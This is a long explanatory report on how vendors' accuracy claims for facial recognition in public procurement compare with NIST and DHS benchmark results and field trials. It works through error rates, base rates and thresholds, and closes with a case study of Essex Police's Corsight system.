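# How vendors' accuracy claims in public AI procurement compare with field performance

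## What does an accuracy figure measure?

Police forces, border agencies, schools and other public bodies buy systems that recognise faces, detect gunfire, scan people for weapons or check travellers against their passport photos. Private vendors supply most of these systems and use accuracy figures to help sell them. An accuracy figure summarises how often a system gives the right answer. A buyer may see several figures for the same product, and they often differ because different people produced them by different methods.

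A vendor claim is the figure a supplier states in marketing, a bid or a briefing. A tender specification is the performance a public buyer writes into its call for bids or its contract. A technology test is a repeatable laboratory run of an algorithm on stored images or video, the same for every product. Field performance is how well the installed system works in real use, with real cameras, settings, staff and people. One kind of figure is often based on another. For example, IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a biometrics company based in France, based a vendor claim on a technology test when it announced "top performance" in a face-search benchmark run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

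To compare accuracy figures, a reader has to know what each one counts. Face recognition has the most developed vocabulary for this, and the same ideas apply to any system that raises alerts, including gunshot detectors.

### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

Face recognition software converts each photograph into a string of numbers called a template, then compares two templates to produce a similarity score. The system reports a match when the score is above a threshold. Each algorithm has its own scale. In the talk *Face Recognition* (2026), Patrick Grother of NIST showed two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. One company's algorithm scored the pair at 6803.72 and another's at 0.4118, and both scores were strong matches. A threshold therefore can't be interpreted without knowing which algorithm it applies to. Grother said the system's owner sets the threshold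 to implement a policy.

Verification, or 1:1 matching, checks a face against one claimed identity, as a phone does when its owner unlocks it. Its main error measure is the false match rate (FMR), the share of comparisons between two different people that the software wrongly reports as a match. Identification, or 1:N matching, compares a face with a list of N people. Live facial recognition does this in real time with faces in a camera feed, using a list called a watchlist. Retrospective facial recognition searches a photo database after the event for an unknown person in a stored image.

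A search can go wrong in two ways, and each has its own rate. The true positive identification rate (TPIR) is the share of searches for people who are on the list that return the right person. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of searches for people who are not on the list that wrongly return someone. The College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, gives an example in its *Terminology* (2022). If ten people on the watchlist walk past and the system picks out nine, the TPIR is 90%. If one person in every 1,000 passers-by sets off a false alert, the FPIR is 0.1%.

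Raising the threshold reduces false alerts but makes the software miss more of the people on the list. The UK's National Physical Laboratory measured this in *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), which tested the software that Essex Police uses with a list of 180,000 faces. At a threshold of 45, the TPIR was 93.8% and the FPIR was 1.20%. At 55, the rates were 89.3% and 0.17%. At 63, the TPIR was 83.1% and there were no false alerts. The software and footage were the same throughout, so a vendor could truthfully advertise either a 94% recognition rate or no false alerts, but not both at once.

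The laboratory's figures, including the zero error rate, came from 3,988 walks past the cameras. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2021), the international standard for such tests, gives a rule of thumb that zero errors in n independent trials supports, with 95% confidence, an error rate no higher than about 3/n. For 3,988 trials, that limit is 0.075%, or about one in 1,300. Only 401 people made the walks, so the trials were not independent and the real uncertainty is wider.

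In retrospective searches, the software commonly applies no threshold and returns its best few candidates, however weak, for a person to review. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021) explains that the FPIR is then 100%, because even a search for someone who is not in the database returns a list of lookalikes. NIST scores these searches by how often the right person is missing from the top candidates, using lists of 1 to 50. A good score is not evidence that the software can detect when someone is not in the database.

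### The base rate

TPIR and FPIR describe the system, but an officer who receives an alert wants to know how likely that alert is to be correct. Precision, the share of a system's alerts that are correct, measures this. It depends on TPIR, FPIR and the base rate, which is how common the thing sought is among everything the system examines.

Suppose 100,000 people walk past a camera and 50 of them are on the watchlist, a base rate of 0.05%. The system has a TPIR of 60% and an FPIR of 0.1%.

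| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the watchlist | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Not on the watchlist | about 100 | about 99,850 | 99,950 |
| Total | about 130 | about 99,870 | 100,000 |

The 30 correct alerts are 60% of 50, and the false alerts are 0.1% of 99,950, or about 100. Precision is 30 out of 130, or about 23%, so roughly three in four alerts are for the wrong person.

In the everyday sense, "accuracy" is the share of all people whom the system handled correctly. It handled 30 listed people and about 99,850 unlisted people correctly, which is 99.88%. A system that never raises an alert would find none of the listed people but score higher, at 99.95%, because it would handle all 99,950 unlisted people correctly.

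The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), makes the same point with email in *What do we need to know about accuracy and statistical accuracy?* (2023). If 90% of the messages reaching an inbox are spam, a filter that labels everything as spam is 90% accurate but blocks every genuine message.

In general, with b for the base rate:

precision = (TPIR × b) / (TPIR × b + FPIR × (1 − b))

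When b is tiny, the second term in the denominator dominates, so precision depends far more on the FPIR than on the TPIR. In the example, raising the TPIR from 60% to 90% lifts precision only from 23% to 31%, while cutting the FPIR from 0.1% to 0.01% lifts it to 75%. Putting 500 listed people in the crowd instead of 50 also lifts precision to 75%, with no change to the system. A vendor can therefore report high precision without improving its product by testing it on a crowd with many listed people.

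The College of Policing's *Key performance metrics* (2022) suggests the example's FPIR of 0.1% as a ceiling for most live deployments. Real systems can do much better. London's Metropolitan Police reported a false alert rate of 0.0003% over more than three million faces, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. At that rate, the invented crowd would produce less than one false alert, and precision would be about 99%.

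A low false alert rate does not guarantee useful alerts. *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026), by Big Brother Watch, a group that campaigns against the technology, reports on a pilot by the British Transport Police, which polices the railways. The force scanned over 330,000 faces and got one alert, which was false. Its false alert rate was therefore about 0.0003%, the same as the Metropolitan Police's, but its precision was zero.

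The international standard discourages single-number summaries of biometric performance for reasons like these. Essex Police, in *Live Facial Recognition*, likewise tells the public that no single figure can explain accuracy. Such figures are still used, sometimes in careful writing. *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance*, an overview from the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, counted 45 of 105 search algorithms as more than 99% accurate in one NIST test. This meant that the software missed fewer than 1% of the people in the database at an FPIR of 0.3%. The definition is reasonable and the overview states it, but in the invented crowd an FPIR of 0.3% would mean 300 false alerts, against at most 50 correct ones.

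### From one comparison to a search

Vendors also quote 1:1 figures, which tend to look better than search figures because each test involves a single comparison. Suppose a product has a false match rate of 1 in 1,000, and a police force uses it at the same threshold to search a watchlist of 1,800 people. If the 1,800 comparisons are independent, the chance that a search produces no false match is 0.999^1,800, or about 0.17. A passer-by who is not on the watchlist would therefore match someone on it about 83% of the time.

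NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* gives the general form:

FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N

When the FMR is far smaller than 1/N, the FPIR is very nearly N × FMR, so a list with ten times as many names produces about ten times the rate of false alerts. This approximation fails when N × FMR is not small. In the example above, it would give an impossible rate of 180%.

The same rule gives the FMR needed for a target FPIR. Holding the FPIR at 0.1% with 1,800 names requires an FMR of about 1 in 1.8 million, so the system's owner must raise the threshold and accept more misses. Apple claims an FMR of about 1 in 1,000,000 for Face ID, the face lock on its phones. That is ample for comparing a stranger with the phone's owner, but a system with the same FMR searching 1,800 names would have an FPIR of about 0.18%, or about 180 false alerts in a crowd of 100,000. NIST calculated that an FPIR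 of 0.25% against a database of 12 million people implies an FMR of roughly 1 in 5 billion.

Testers use the same proportionality to estimate results for smaller lists. The National Physical Laboratory measured false alerts against 180,000 faces, far more than police forces load into a live system, so that there would be more errors to count. It then scaled down the FPIR of 0.17% at threshold 55 to predict a rate of 1 in 5,700 for a list of 18,000 and 1 in 57,000 for a list of 1,800. Both predictions are based on seven false alerts, all of which occurred with the 180,000-face list.

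ISO/IEC plots measured results for one face system with lists of 16,000 to about 691,000 people and finds the approximation roughly right. But the approximation can fail in two ways.

Some algorithms do not search a list of N people by making N separate comparisons. NIST describes a "significant minority" that work differently, including some that adjust their scores to keep the false positive identification rate (FPIR) level as the list grows. These algorithms miss more people instead, because lookalikes on a longer list push the right person out of the results. The distinction matters for the College of Policing's guidance, which says that the number of false alerts depends greatly on how many people pass the camera and less on the size of the watchlist. For software that makes N separate comparisons, the expected number of false alerts is the number of searches times N times the false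 match rate (FMR), so doubling the list increases false alerts as much as doubling the crowd.

A single false match rate (FMR) also hides differences between people. Grother showed results for an algorithm with its threshold set to a nominal FMR of about 1 in 33,000. Among men aged 20 to 35 from the same part of the world, the measured rate ranged from about 1 in 24,000 to about 1 in 1,550, depending on the region. NIST's fuller formula therefore adds up the expected false matches for each group, weighted by the group's numbers on the watchlist. Two forces with identical software and equally long watchlists can see different false alert rates if different people are on their lists or walk past their cameras.

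### Three kinds of test

An error rate is only as reliable as the ground truth used to calculate it, meaning independent knowledge of the correct answers. ISO/IEC sorts biometric tests into three types that differ mainly in how much ground truth the tester has and how much of the real system the test includes.

In a technology evaluation, the tester runs algorithms on a fixed collection of samples that the developers have not seen. The tester knows who is in each picture, apart from labelling mistakes, and can repeat the run exactly. Cameras, lighting and queues affect the results only through their effects on the stored pictures.

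In a scenario evaluation, volunteers use complete systems, cameras included, in a mock-up of the real setting. The Bipartisan Policy Center describes one that the US Department of Homeland Security ran in 2022, with 575 volunteers, four camera systems and ten matching algorithms. When people walked through in pairs, the best combination of camera and algorithm correctly identified 97.4% of them, the median 93% and the worst 64.4%. About 97% of the errors were attributed to the cameras and 3% to the matching software. A laboratory comparison of the ten algorithms on stored pictures would have shown a buyer very little of that variation.

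An operational evaluation measures an installed system with its real users. It comes closest to answering the buyer's question, but it is the hardest to do well. The tester doesn't control the people or the surroundings, cannot repeat the test under the same conditions, and may have no reliable way to establish who each person was. The Bipartisan Policy Center found in 2023 that no independent body runs such tests across varied sites and publishes the results. Some vendors and their customers run their own tests, but they often keep the results private.

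A test that uses footage from the street can still be a technology evaluation. The National Physical Laboratory used footage of real crowds from five live police deployments in London and Cardiff, but it processed the footage offline, years later, so it correctly calls its work a technology evaluation. The College of Policing advises police buyers to treat NIST's results as a starting point and then to measure how the specific algorithm they will use performs on operationally realistic data.

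### The misses nobody sees

When a live system raises an alert, a person checks it. An operator compares the two faces, and an officer may stop the passer-by and ask for a name, so the force gets some evidence of whether the alert was correct. That evidence is sometimes weak, since an operator can mark an alert as false just by looking at the pictures. When the system raises no alert, nobody checks, so the records don't distinguish a wanted person it missed from the thousands of passers-by who were never wanted.

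The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) is a public log of the force's live facial recognition. Its entry for a six-hour deployment on Ilford High Street on 6 January lists a watchlist of 16,843 people, an estimated 18,285 faces seen, 12 alerts, all confirmed as correct, and seven arrests. The log has separate columns for confirmed and unconfirmed false alerts, but it cannot have one for missed people because nobody knows how many of the 16,843 were in Ilford that day.

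Field records can therefore support a figure for precision and a fair estimate of the FPIR, but not a TPIR. Claims of perfect accuracy usually rely on the TPIR being unknown. Sussex Police described its system as "100 percent" accurate after all 61 alerts from 180,000 scanned faces proved correct, according to Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop*. That is an excellent record on false alerts, but the TPIR was 100% only if 61 people on the watchlist walked past, and about 10% if 600 did. The alerts would be the same in either case.

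Measuring how often a system misses people on a watchlist requires planting known people in the crowd. Under the College of Policing's method, officers or staff are put on a separate "Blue Watchlist" and walk through the crowd, and testers count how often the system picks them out. The National Physical Laboratory used a similar method on a larger scale. Its 401 volunteers, mostly hired extras, wore barcoded badges, which staff scanned on every walk to record how many chances the system had to recognise them.

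Volunteers planted in a crowd still behave differently from wanted people. The organisers asked them to walk normally and not to look down at their phones as they approached the camera. The laboratory acknowledges that some people in a real crowd avoid showing their faces, by accident or on purpose, and it measured only faces that the system had a fair chance to process. A TPIR from a seeded trial is the best available measure of how often a system misses people, but it is probably too high for people who are trying not to be found.

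## How do the benchmarks that vendors cite work?

Many of the figures in face recognition marketing come from two American testing programmes. NIST runs a technology test, in which matching algorithms process stored photographs. The Department of Homeland Security runs a scenario test, the Biometric Technology Rally, in which volunteers walk past working cameras.

### Inside the NIST evaluation

NIST used to call its programme the Face Recognition Vendor Test, and some companies still use that name. According to NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations*, tests of who is in a picture now belong to the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE), and other tasks, such as estimating a person's age, belong to a sister programme.

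Developers anywhere can enter for free. A developer compiles its algorithm into a software library that fits NIST's programming interface, and NIST runs the library without seeing how it works. NIST does not release the test photographs, so nobody can train an algorithm on them. Since October 2026, newcomers to the 1:N test have also had to reach a minimum accuracy at 1:1 matching, according to *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation* (Singal, 2026).

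NIST's report on algorithms submitted in 2018 calls them prototypes, mostly from the research laboratories of commercial suppliers, so the entries are not necessarily products. A score applies to the code that a company submitted on a certain date, and a buyer has to find out whether the product on offer contains the same code. Comparing names may not help. Essex Police uses a Corsight product named Apollo 4, while the Corsight entry that Grother linked to in NIST's 1:1 results is labelled corsight_003.

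Old versions can be much worse. The two algorithms that strongly matched Grother's photographs of John Lennon were from 2024 and 2025. Two from 2014 failed to match the same pair, including one from NEC, a Japanese company whose later algorithms have led NIST's tables. Grother advised buyers to write regular software updates into their contracts.

The photographs come from several sources and vary in quality. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) describes the visa-type pictures as high quality. Staff at an application office take them with a dedicated camera, in good light, with the person facing forward and without glasses. Border pictures are of medium quality and vary more in head position, cropping and exposure. Other sets consist of police mugshots, profile views, webcam pictures and photos from traveller kiosks.

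For the 1:N test, NIST assembles a gallery, the database that the algorithm will search. It also prepares search photos, some of people who have another picture in the gallery and some of people who don't. For each search photo, the algorithm returns a list of candidates with similarity scores. NIST uses the searches for people outside the gallery to calculate the FPIR, and those for people in it to calculate the miss rate, which is 100% minus the TPIR.

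Each developer uses its own score scale, so NIST compares algorithms at the same false alarm rate rather than the same threshold. For the main 1:N table, NIST sets each algorithm's threshold to give an FPIR of 0.003, or three false alarms in 1,000 searches, and compares the resulting miss rates. A separate table applies no threshold and is suited to investigators who review a list of candidates themselves.

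The 1:1 test works similarly, with pairs of photos. To measure the false match rate, NIST pairs photos of different people of the same sex, age and ethnicity, who are harder to tell apart than random strangers. The table reports the false non-match rate, the share of same-person pairs that the algorithm rejects, usually at a false match rate of one in a million. In March 2026, Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reported that Iris ID's algorithm rejected 1.08% of same-person pairs of border photos and ranked 112th among more than 350 entries.

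NIST can find these thresholds because it knows who is in every picture. A police force has to choose its threshold without that information. Copying the threshold from NIST's test would not reproduce the FPIR of 0.003, because the force's list and crowd are different.

### How the ranking changes with the pictures

The top vendors have very low error rates. In 2025 NEC had the best result in the world for searches of 12 million mugshots, with an error rate of 0.07%, or seven misses in every 10,000 searches, according to Biometric Update's *NEC and Keyless identify high marks in NIST face biometrics benchmark*. In August 2026 IDEMIA Public Security announced that it ranked first in all the mugshot searches, including the one with 12 million people, and in searches that match visa and border photos. *New NIST FRTE 1:N results illustrate facial recognition accuracy's multidimensionality* (Singal,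 2026) reports that TrueSight Laboratories, a little-known American developer, rose in the 1:N (one-to-many search) rankings a month later.

Singal (2026) reports in *NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening* that the gaps between the leaders are also shrinking. This makes rank less informative. An algorithm that missed 0.10% of people would rank below one that missed 0.07%, but the difference is only three more misses per 10,000 searches.

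Which algorithm ranks first depends on the image set. In an earlier edition of the 1:N test, NEC led on kiosk photos and on photos taken many years apart, while the Chinese companies Cloudwalk and SenseTime led on other sets, Cloudwalk on border photos and full profiles and SenseTime on webcam photos, according to Biometric Update's *NEC facial recognition takes top score*. Ranks vary more further down the table. Biometric Update's *Entrust face biometrics show major gains in NIST FRTE* reports that one algorithm from the identity company Entrust placed anywhere from 131st to 181st in January 2026, depending on the photos. The September 2026 update of the 1:1 test also had different leaders on different benchmarks, according to Singal (2026), in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*.

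The effect on accuracy is larger than the effect on rank. The Bipartisan Policy Center counted the algorithms that were more than 99% accurate on each kind of photo in April 2023. The 1:N counts again assume an FPIR of 0.3%. For 1:1 checks, more than 99% accurate meant rejecting fewer than 1% of same-person pairs at an FMR of one in 100,000 or stricter.

| Test | Algorithms above 99% |
|---|---|
| Mugshot against 1.6 million mugshots | 45 of 105 |
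| Mugshot against 3 million mugshots, 12 or more years apart | 3 |
| Webcam photo against 1.6 million mugshots | 3 |
| Posed photo against one visa photo | 233 of 503 |
| Unposed photo against one kiosk photo | 0 of 503 |

Forty-five developers could truthfully have claimed that their entries were "99% accurate" on mugshots, but at least 42 of them could not have claimed this for webcam photos. Algorithms have improved since 2023, so these counts are out of date, but they show how much measured accuracy depends on the type of photo.

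NIST publishes so many tables that a vendor can usually find one in which it ranks well. ROC (2025), a Denver company, presented its system as the leading American-made one in NIST's tests. Biometric Update's *ROC highlights facial recognition algorithm's consistent performance in NIST tests* ranked it first among Western vendors on some image sets and second, behind NEC, on profile photos and search speed. This comparison leaves out Chinese competitors and counts NEC, a Japanese company, as Western.

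IDEMIA's announcement gives ranks and a reduction of more than 40% in identification errors on visa and border photos since the company's 2025 entry, but no error rate. The reduction could be from 5% to 2.9% or from 0.5% to 0.29%.

The company also reported a "top tier" result for fairness in false positives and told customers that they could therefore be confident of complying with the world's most demanding AI regulations. The NIST data can't support that claim. The false positive table comes from one gallery of about 350,000 people, in which the largest demographic group has nearly nine times as many members as the smallest. An algorithm has more chances to make a false match in a larger group. NIST warns that the table does not generalise to other galleries, and recommends using it to compare algorithms on this gallery and to show that an algorithm's error rates differ between groups.

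### The Biometric Technology Rally

The Biometric Technology Rally adds cameras and moving people to the evaluation. Homeland Security holds it at a test facility in Maryland, where it built a mock security checkpoint for the first Rally in March 2018. Biometric Update reported in *DHS 'very pleased' with Biometric Technology Rally, results will drive future R&D* that 364 volunteers completed 4,368 assessments of the systems, or 12 each. FedScoop reported that in 2019 the organisers gave 12 companies side-by-side lanes and sent more than 400 paid volunteers through them over two weeks.

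Later Rallies made the task harder. For the 2020 Rally, the department planned to give each company about six by eight feet of floor and to check whether its cameras captured bystanders who had not agreed to take part, according to Nextgov's *DHS Launches Third Biometric Rally to Assess How the Tech Works* (2020). The 2022 Rally tested 40 combinations of camera system and matching algorithm over 11 days, with volunteers from 54 countries, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *DHS announces results of 2022 Biometric Technology Rally*.

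In 2022 the volunteers walked through in groups of two and four while eight to ten others passed in adjacent lanes as bystanders. Each camera system submitted its single best photo of each participant, and each algorithm tried to identify the person in it. The main measure was the true identification rate, the share of people using the system who were identified correctly. The best combination of camera system and algorithm scored 97.4% with both group sizes, while the worst fell from 64.4% with pairs to 59.8% with groups of four.

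Seventeen of the 40 combinations of algorithm and camera system identified more than 95% of the people who walked through in pairs. According to the Bipartisan Policy Center, those 17 included nine of the ten algorithms but only two of the four camera systems, so no algorithm exceeded 95% with either of the other two.

The camera also seems to affect which groups a system serves badly, so a demographic result from one set of equipment may not hold for another. In 2021 the median system did worse on women and on people with darker skin. In 2022 most of the combinations that passed were more accurate for women than for men, and one camera system did better on darker-skinned volunteers with every algorithm.

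The Rally produces more than one kind of score, so a vendor's claim depends on which one it quotes. Paravision's *Benchmarked performance for your peace of mind* states that the company's technology achieved a "100% True Identification rate" across gender, race and skin tone in the 2021 and 2022 Rallies. Yet no combination of camera and algorithm in 2022 identified more than 97.4% of all the people who used it. Paravision was most likely quoting the matching rate, which is the share of submitted photos that the algorithm identified correctly. That rate excludes everyone the camera failed to photograph. It is a fair measure of a company that supplies only the algorithm, but travellers the camera misses still have to queue for a manual check.

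### What the tests leave out

NIST tests only one part of a buyer's system, the algorithm. Grother's slides showed the full system: a scene, a camera, the algorithm, a list of candidates and a human reviewer. They also showed most of the research effort going into the algorithm, and included the words "buyer beware".

Grother also described a "capture envelope", the range of head position, lighting, expression, resolution, blur, obstruction and compression within which face recognition should work. He said a search inside the envelope will succeed 100% of the time if the algorithm is a recent leading one, the database holds a picture of the person that isn't too old, and nobody has manipulated the image. Twins, demographic differences and deliberate attacks are further exceptions.

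The best algorithms can recognize a face even in difficult photos. Grother placed his own 2004 portrait in a gallery with 12 million other people and searched it with ten algorithms, which found him from photos in shadow, from steep angles and in full profile. Searches with other photos of him gave only a weak match or did not return him among the first 50 candidates. Because the test used only one man's face, it doesn't show how often such searches succeed.

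IPVM, a trade publication that covers security cameras, tested commercial facial recognition systems from eight vendors, including Hikvision, Avigilon and Verkada. It varied the camera tilt, the lighting and the angle from which people approached, and it tested people in groups and people wearing accessories. According to Biometric Update's *IPVM launches evaluation of facial recognition systems in real-world conditions*, the systems' performance differed widely and often fell short of vendors' claims of 99% accuracy or better. Mert Karakaya, an IPVM research engineer, said those claims came from "idealized or simplified testing environments".

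Some of the systems did well with small watchlists but struggled with a database of close to 2,500 faces, while the leading algorithms in NIST's tests search 12 million. The article gives no error rates, so the size of the shortfall is unclear, and the test covered only eight vendors. Still, the difference in database size suggests that buyers can't assume an ordinary camera system uses software comparable to NIST's top performers or gives it pictures of similar quality.

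Neither programme tests the people who act on the results. The Bipartisan Policy Center found in 2023 that no standardised independent test measured automation bias among face recognition operators, meaning their tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily.

Canmetin, Zaccour and Rocher (2025), researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute, argue in a Tech Policy Press essay, *Why We Shouldn't Trust Facial Recognition's Glowing Test Scores*, that these omissions make benchmark scores a poor basis for deployment. They contrast scores as high as 99.95% with wrongful stops and arrests, and with a review of the Metropolitan Police's early live trials that could confirm only eight of 42 matches. They attribute the gap to the quality of the images, the size of the datasets and the mix of people in them.

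Their best-supported point is about image quality. They note that 14% of the images in the NIST dataset they discuss are webcam pictures from service desks, that the dataset also includes mugshots, and that neither kind resembles a blurred face in a rainy street. The results from the Rally and IPVM also support this point.

Whether the benchmark's galleries are too small depends on the use. According to the essay, galleries of 12 million are too small to represent systems that search hundreds of millions of faces from the internet, and accuracy could fall much further at that scale. But the Metropolitan Police's watchlist on Ilford High Street had 16,843 names, about 700 times fewer than NIST's largest gallery. For software that compares a face with each name separately, the FPIR at NIST's threshold would be about 700 times lower. In gallery size, the benchmark is harder than live police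 use, so it understates what a vendor's product can do.

The essay's main example on the mix of people tested is the National Physical Laboratory's testing for the Metropolitan Police, which included few people aged 12 to 18 and no younger children. Grother provided some evidence that this shortage of young people matters. With one algorithm and border photos taken ten years apart, the miss rate for people first photographed as young teenagers was 15.5% for girls and 22.3% for boys. NIST had measured these rates, but a buyer who looked only at the headline score would not see them.

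The usual reply to such criticism is that standard tests are designed to rank algorithms and track progress, not to forecast results at one site. Canmetin and colleagues partly agree, calling the benchmarks "invaluable for tracking advances". Karakaya likewise calls NIST's work an excellent baseline for algorithms. To compare hundreds of algorithms fairly, a tester has to give them all the same pictures, and those pictures cannot match every buyer's cameras.

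NIST itself goes further than that reply in one respect, saying that its vendor tests should help US government and law enforcement agencies decide where and how to deploy face recognition, which is more than ranking. Grother's slides, however, listed "absolute" and "relative" performance among the things the benchmarks provide, then put an exclamation mark before "certification" and "procurement". That mark means "not" in programming, so he apparently meant that a good score neither certifies a product nor settles a purchase.

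The two positions are compatible if a buyer draws up a shortlist from NIST's tables, using the results for the image set most like its own pictures, and tests the complete system before signing. The reply is a better defense of NIST than of vendors, who present a score from a ranking exercise as the accuracy a customer will get.

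## What did tests of the Essex Police system find?

Essex Police has published unusually full records of its live facial recognition, which allow the sales claims for one product to be compared with laboratory results, a field trial and daily use. Digital Barriers supplies the software platform under contract to the force, and the matching algorithm, Apollo 4, comes from Corsight AI, an Israeli biometrics company. Essex Police has used vans with the system in the county's towns since August 2024, and a policy it shares with Kent Police provides for using the same software in both counties.

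### What the supplier told the force

Public bodies in Britain have a legal duty to consider whether their policies could discriminate. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled South Wales Police's live facial recognition unlawful, partly because the force had not met that duty. Essex Police therefore asked its supplier, Corsight, for independent evidence on bias, and Corsight sent results from two American tests from 2022. Stephen Jennings, the detective superintendent who authorises the force's deployments, sets out the results in *Equality impact assessment* (2026).

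One set of figures was false match rates from NIST. According to Jennings, NIST sets the threshold so that one in 1,000 comparisons between different white men gives a false match, then applies the same threshold to other groups. Corsight's rates were 0.10% for white men, 0.07% for Black men, 0.05% for white women and 0.11% for Black women. The force's documents call the difference between the highest and lowest rates, 0.0006, the "bias differential". Corsight told the force that this was the lowest of any algorithm NIST had tested.

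Computer Weekly's *Essex Police discloses ‘incoherent’ facial recognition assessment* reports that the magazine checked that claim in 2025 and found nothing in NIST's public tables to support the figure or the ranking. One of NIST's measures of bias compares groups that differ in age, sex and ethnicity, dividing the highest group's false match rate by the lowest group's. Corsight's ratio was 113. At least 21 algorithms had a smaller ratio, and IDEMIA had the smallest, at 5.

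The difference between two error rates can be tiny even when one rate is many times the other. If an algorithm wrongly matches one pair in 10,000 in one group and one pair in a million in another, the difference is about 0.0001, a sixth of Corsight's, but the first group's rate is 100 times the second's. A vendor can also shrink the difference just by raising the threshold, because every group's rate then falls.

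NIST also confirmed to Computer Weekly that the rates came from 1:1 comparisons, whereas the police search a list. Essex watchlists average about 2,000 people, so at a false match rate of one in 1,000, software that compared each face on the list separately would wrongly flag most passers-by. The four rates therefore apply to a setting that Essex Police would never use. The algorithm tested was from 2022, and Corsight had sent NIST nothing newer by May 2025, although most developers submit a version every year or two.

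The other set of results came from Homeland Security's 2022 Biometric Technology Rally, where Corsight's algorithm had the alias "Tioga". Its matching rate, which counts only the people a camera managed to photograph, was 99.8% overall and above 99.3% for every skin tone group. Jake Hurfurt of Big Brother Watch pointed out to Computer Weekly that the Rally's bias results covered only correct matches, so they couldn't show whether the algorithm mistakes one person for another more often in some groups. That kind of error leads police to stop innocent people.

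Corsight went further in its marketing, ranking itself "#1" overall and for dark-skinned, Asian and female faces. Homeland Security told IPVM in August 2023 that it did not know what "#1" referred to, according to Computer Weekly. The Rally's rules also required companies to clear any claims about their results with the department. IPVM noted that several other manufacturers had achieved similar results.

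Corsight told Computer Weekly that the publication's facts were "partial, manipulated and misleading", and that tests by NIST and others had proved Corsight's algorithms the least biased in the industry. It didn't specify which facts were wrong or where the 0.0006 figure came from. Essex Police kept the claims. In February 2026, nine months after the article, Jennings still described the differential as the lowest NIST had observed and the algorithm as top ranked at the Rally.

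### The force's own checks

In its first impact assessment, the force promised a threshold of "0.6 or above" because, it said, false alerts were equally likely for all groups at that level. The figure came from the National Physical Laboratory's test of an NEC algorithm used by the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police. Essex uses Corsight's algorithm, which scores faces on a different scale, so the NEC result can't establish a safe threshold for it. Karen Yeung, a law professor at the University of Birmingham, called the assessment "clearly inadequate". The force replied that its contract required the supplier to ensure enough testing to show that the software met the tender specification, which left the vendor responsible for checking its own product.

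Essex Police ran an acceptance test on 23 and 24 July 2024, before the system went live. Police officers of different ages, sexes and ethnicities took part, and Jennings reports that there were no false alerts at a threshold of 0.45, or 45 on the 100-point scale the force now uses. He does not say how many times they walked past the cameras or what share of them the system recognised. The National Physical Laboratory later estimated one false alert per 8,300 passers-by at that threshold with 1,800 people on the watchlist. A two-day test with officers would therefore very probably have produced no false alerts, whether or not the system was fair. The force then chose a stricter threshold, 55, and has used it for every deployment since.

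The force examined its system again after its first false alert, in Southend on 19 October 2024. The cameras had scanned 39,401 faces against a watchlist of 1,322 people and raised five alerts, one for the wrong person. Staff traced the error to a low-resolution thumbnail on the watchlist. They then replayed the day's footage at a threshold of 40. The software picked out the same five people and four more, who appeared to be on the watchlist, although staff could not be sure.

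If those four matches were correct, the live system found four wanted people and missed another four. The evidence is weak, because at the laboratory's false alert rate for a threshold of 40, a crowd of that size would produce about eight false alerts, so some of the four may have been lookalikes. Jennings concluded that the software had no fault and that the threshold explained the misses.

### Two tests at the same threshold

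The force then commissioned two independent evaluations, one from the National Physical Laboratory and one from Matt Bland and Jacob Verrey of the University of Cambridge. The Cambridge report, *Live Facial Recognition: Accuracy, Watchlists, and Deterrence*, is on the Essex Police website. Both evaluations measured how often the system found people known to be present, and their results differed widely.

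| | National Physical Laboratory | Cambridge |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Recorded video from London and Cardiff, 2022 | Working police vans in Chelmsford, 2025 |
| People to find | 401 people, mostly from acting and extras agencies | 188 paid actors |
| TPIR at threshold 55 | 89.3% | 50.7% |
| Groups recognised most often | Black men, but the difference was not statistically significant | Men and Black participants, with a statistically significant difference for Black participants |
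| View on thresholds | Fair at 55 and above; below that, it depends on the list size | The force could safely go lower than 55 |

The Cambridge rate comes from Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. The details of the trial come from Wilding and Booth's *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*, a joint report for Liberty Investigates and the Guardian. Both articles say false alerts were extremely rare, which agrees with the laboratory's result.

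The best-supported explanation for the gap is that the Cambridge trial tested more of the system. Its actors walked past the actual equipment in Chelmsford, whereas the laboratory ran Corsight's software on video from other forces' deployments, all on bright days. The laboratory's result therefore doesn't cover the cameras on the Essex vans or where officers parked them. According to Essex Police, both studies found that environmental conditions affect how well the algorithm identifies people. In the laboratory's data, the TPIR varied from 84% on one day in Oxford Street to 93% at Piccadilly Circus. That nine-point spread is much smaller than the 39-point gap between the studies, so conditions in Chelmsford would have to have been much worse to explain it.

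The Southend replay gives some support to that idea. In the laboratory's test, lowering the threshold from 55 to 40 raised the TPIR only from 89% to 95%, because most correct matches already scored above 55. In Southend the same change may have doubled the number of correct matches, which would happen if the Essex cameras produced poorer pictures and therefore lower scores for the right people. The Cambridge advice that the force could lower its threshold is also consistent with this.

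Other explanations are guesses. The software may have changed between the actors' walks in February 2025 and the laboratory's test that May, but the force's documents mention changes by Corsight only after the Cambridge report arrived. The actors in Chelmsford may have hidden their faces more than the people in the laboratory's test, whom the organisers had asked not to look down at their phones. The way walks were counted probably doesn't explain much, because the laboratory logged every walk and allowed for those in which the software registered no face.

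In November 2025, the county's Data Ethics Committee, an independent group that advises Essex public services, told the force not to ignore either study and suggested bringing the two teams together to work out why their results differed (ecda, *Data Ethics Committee minutes*, 2025). Essex Police's later account of its response lists discussions with the supplier, the committee and the government's police science adviser, but doesn't mention a meeting between the two teams.

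### Who the system recognises

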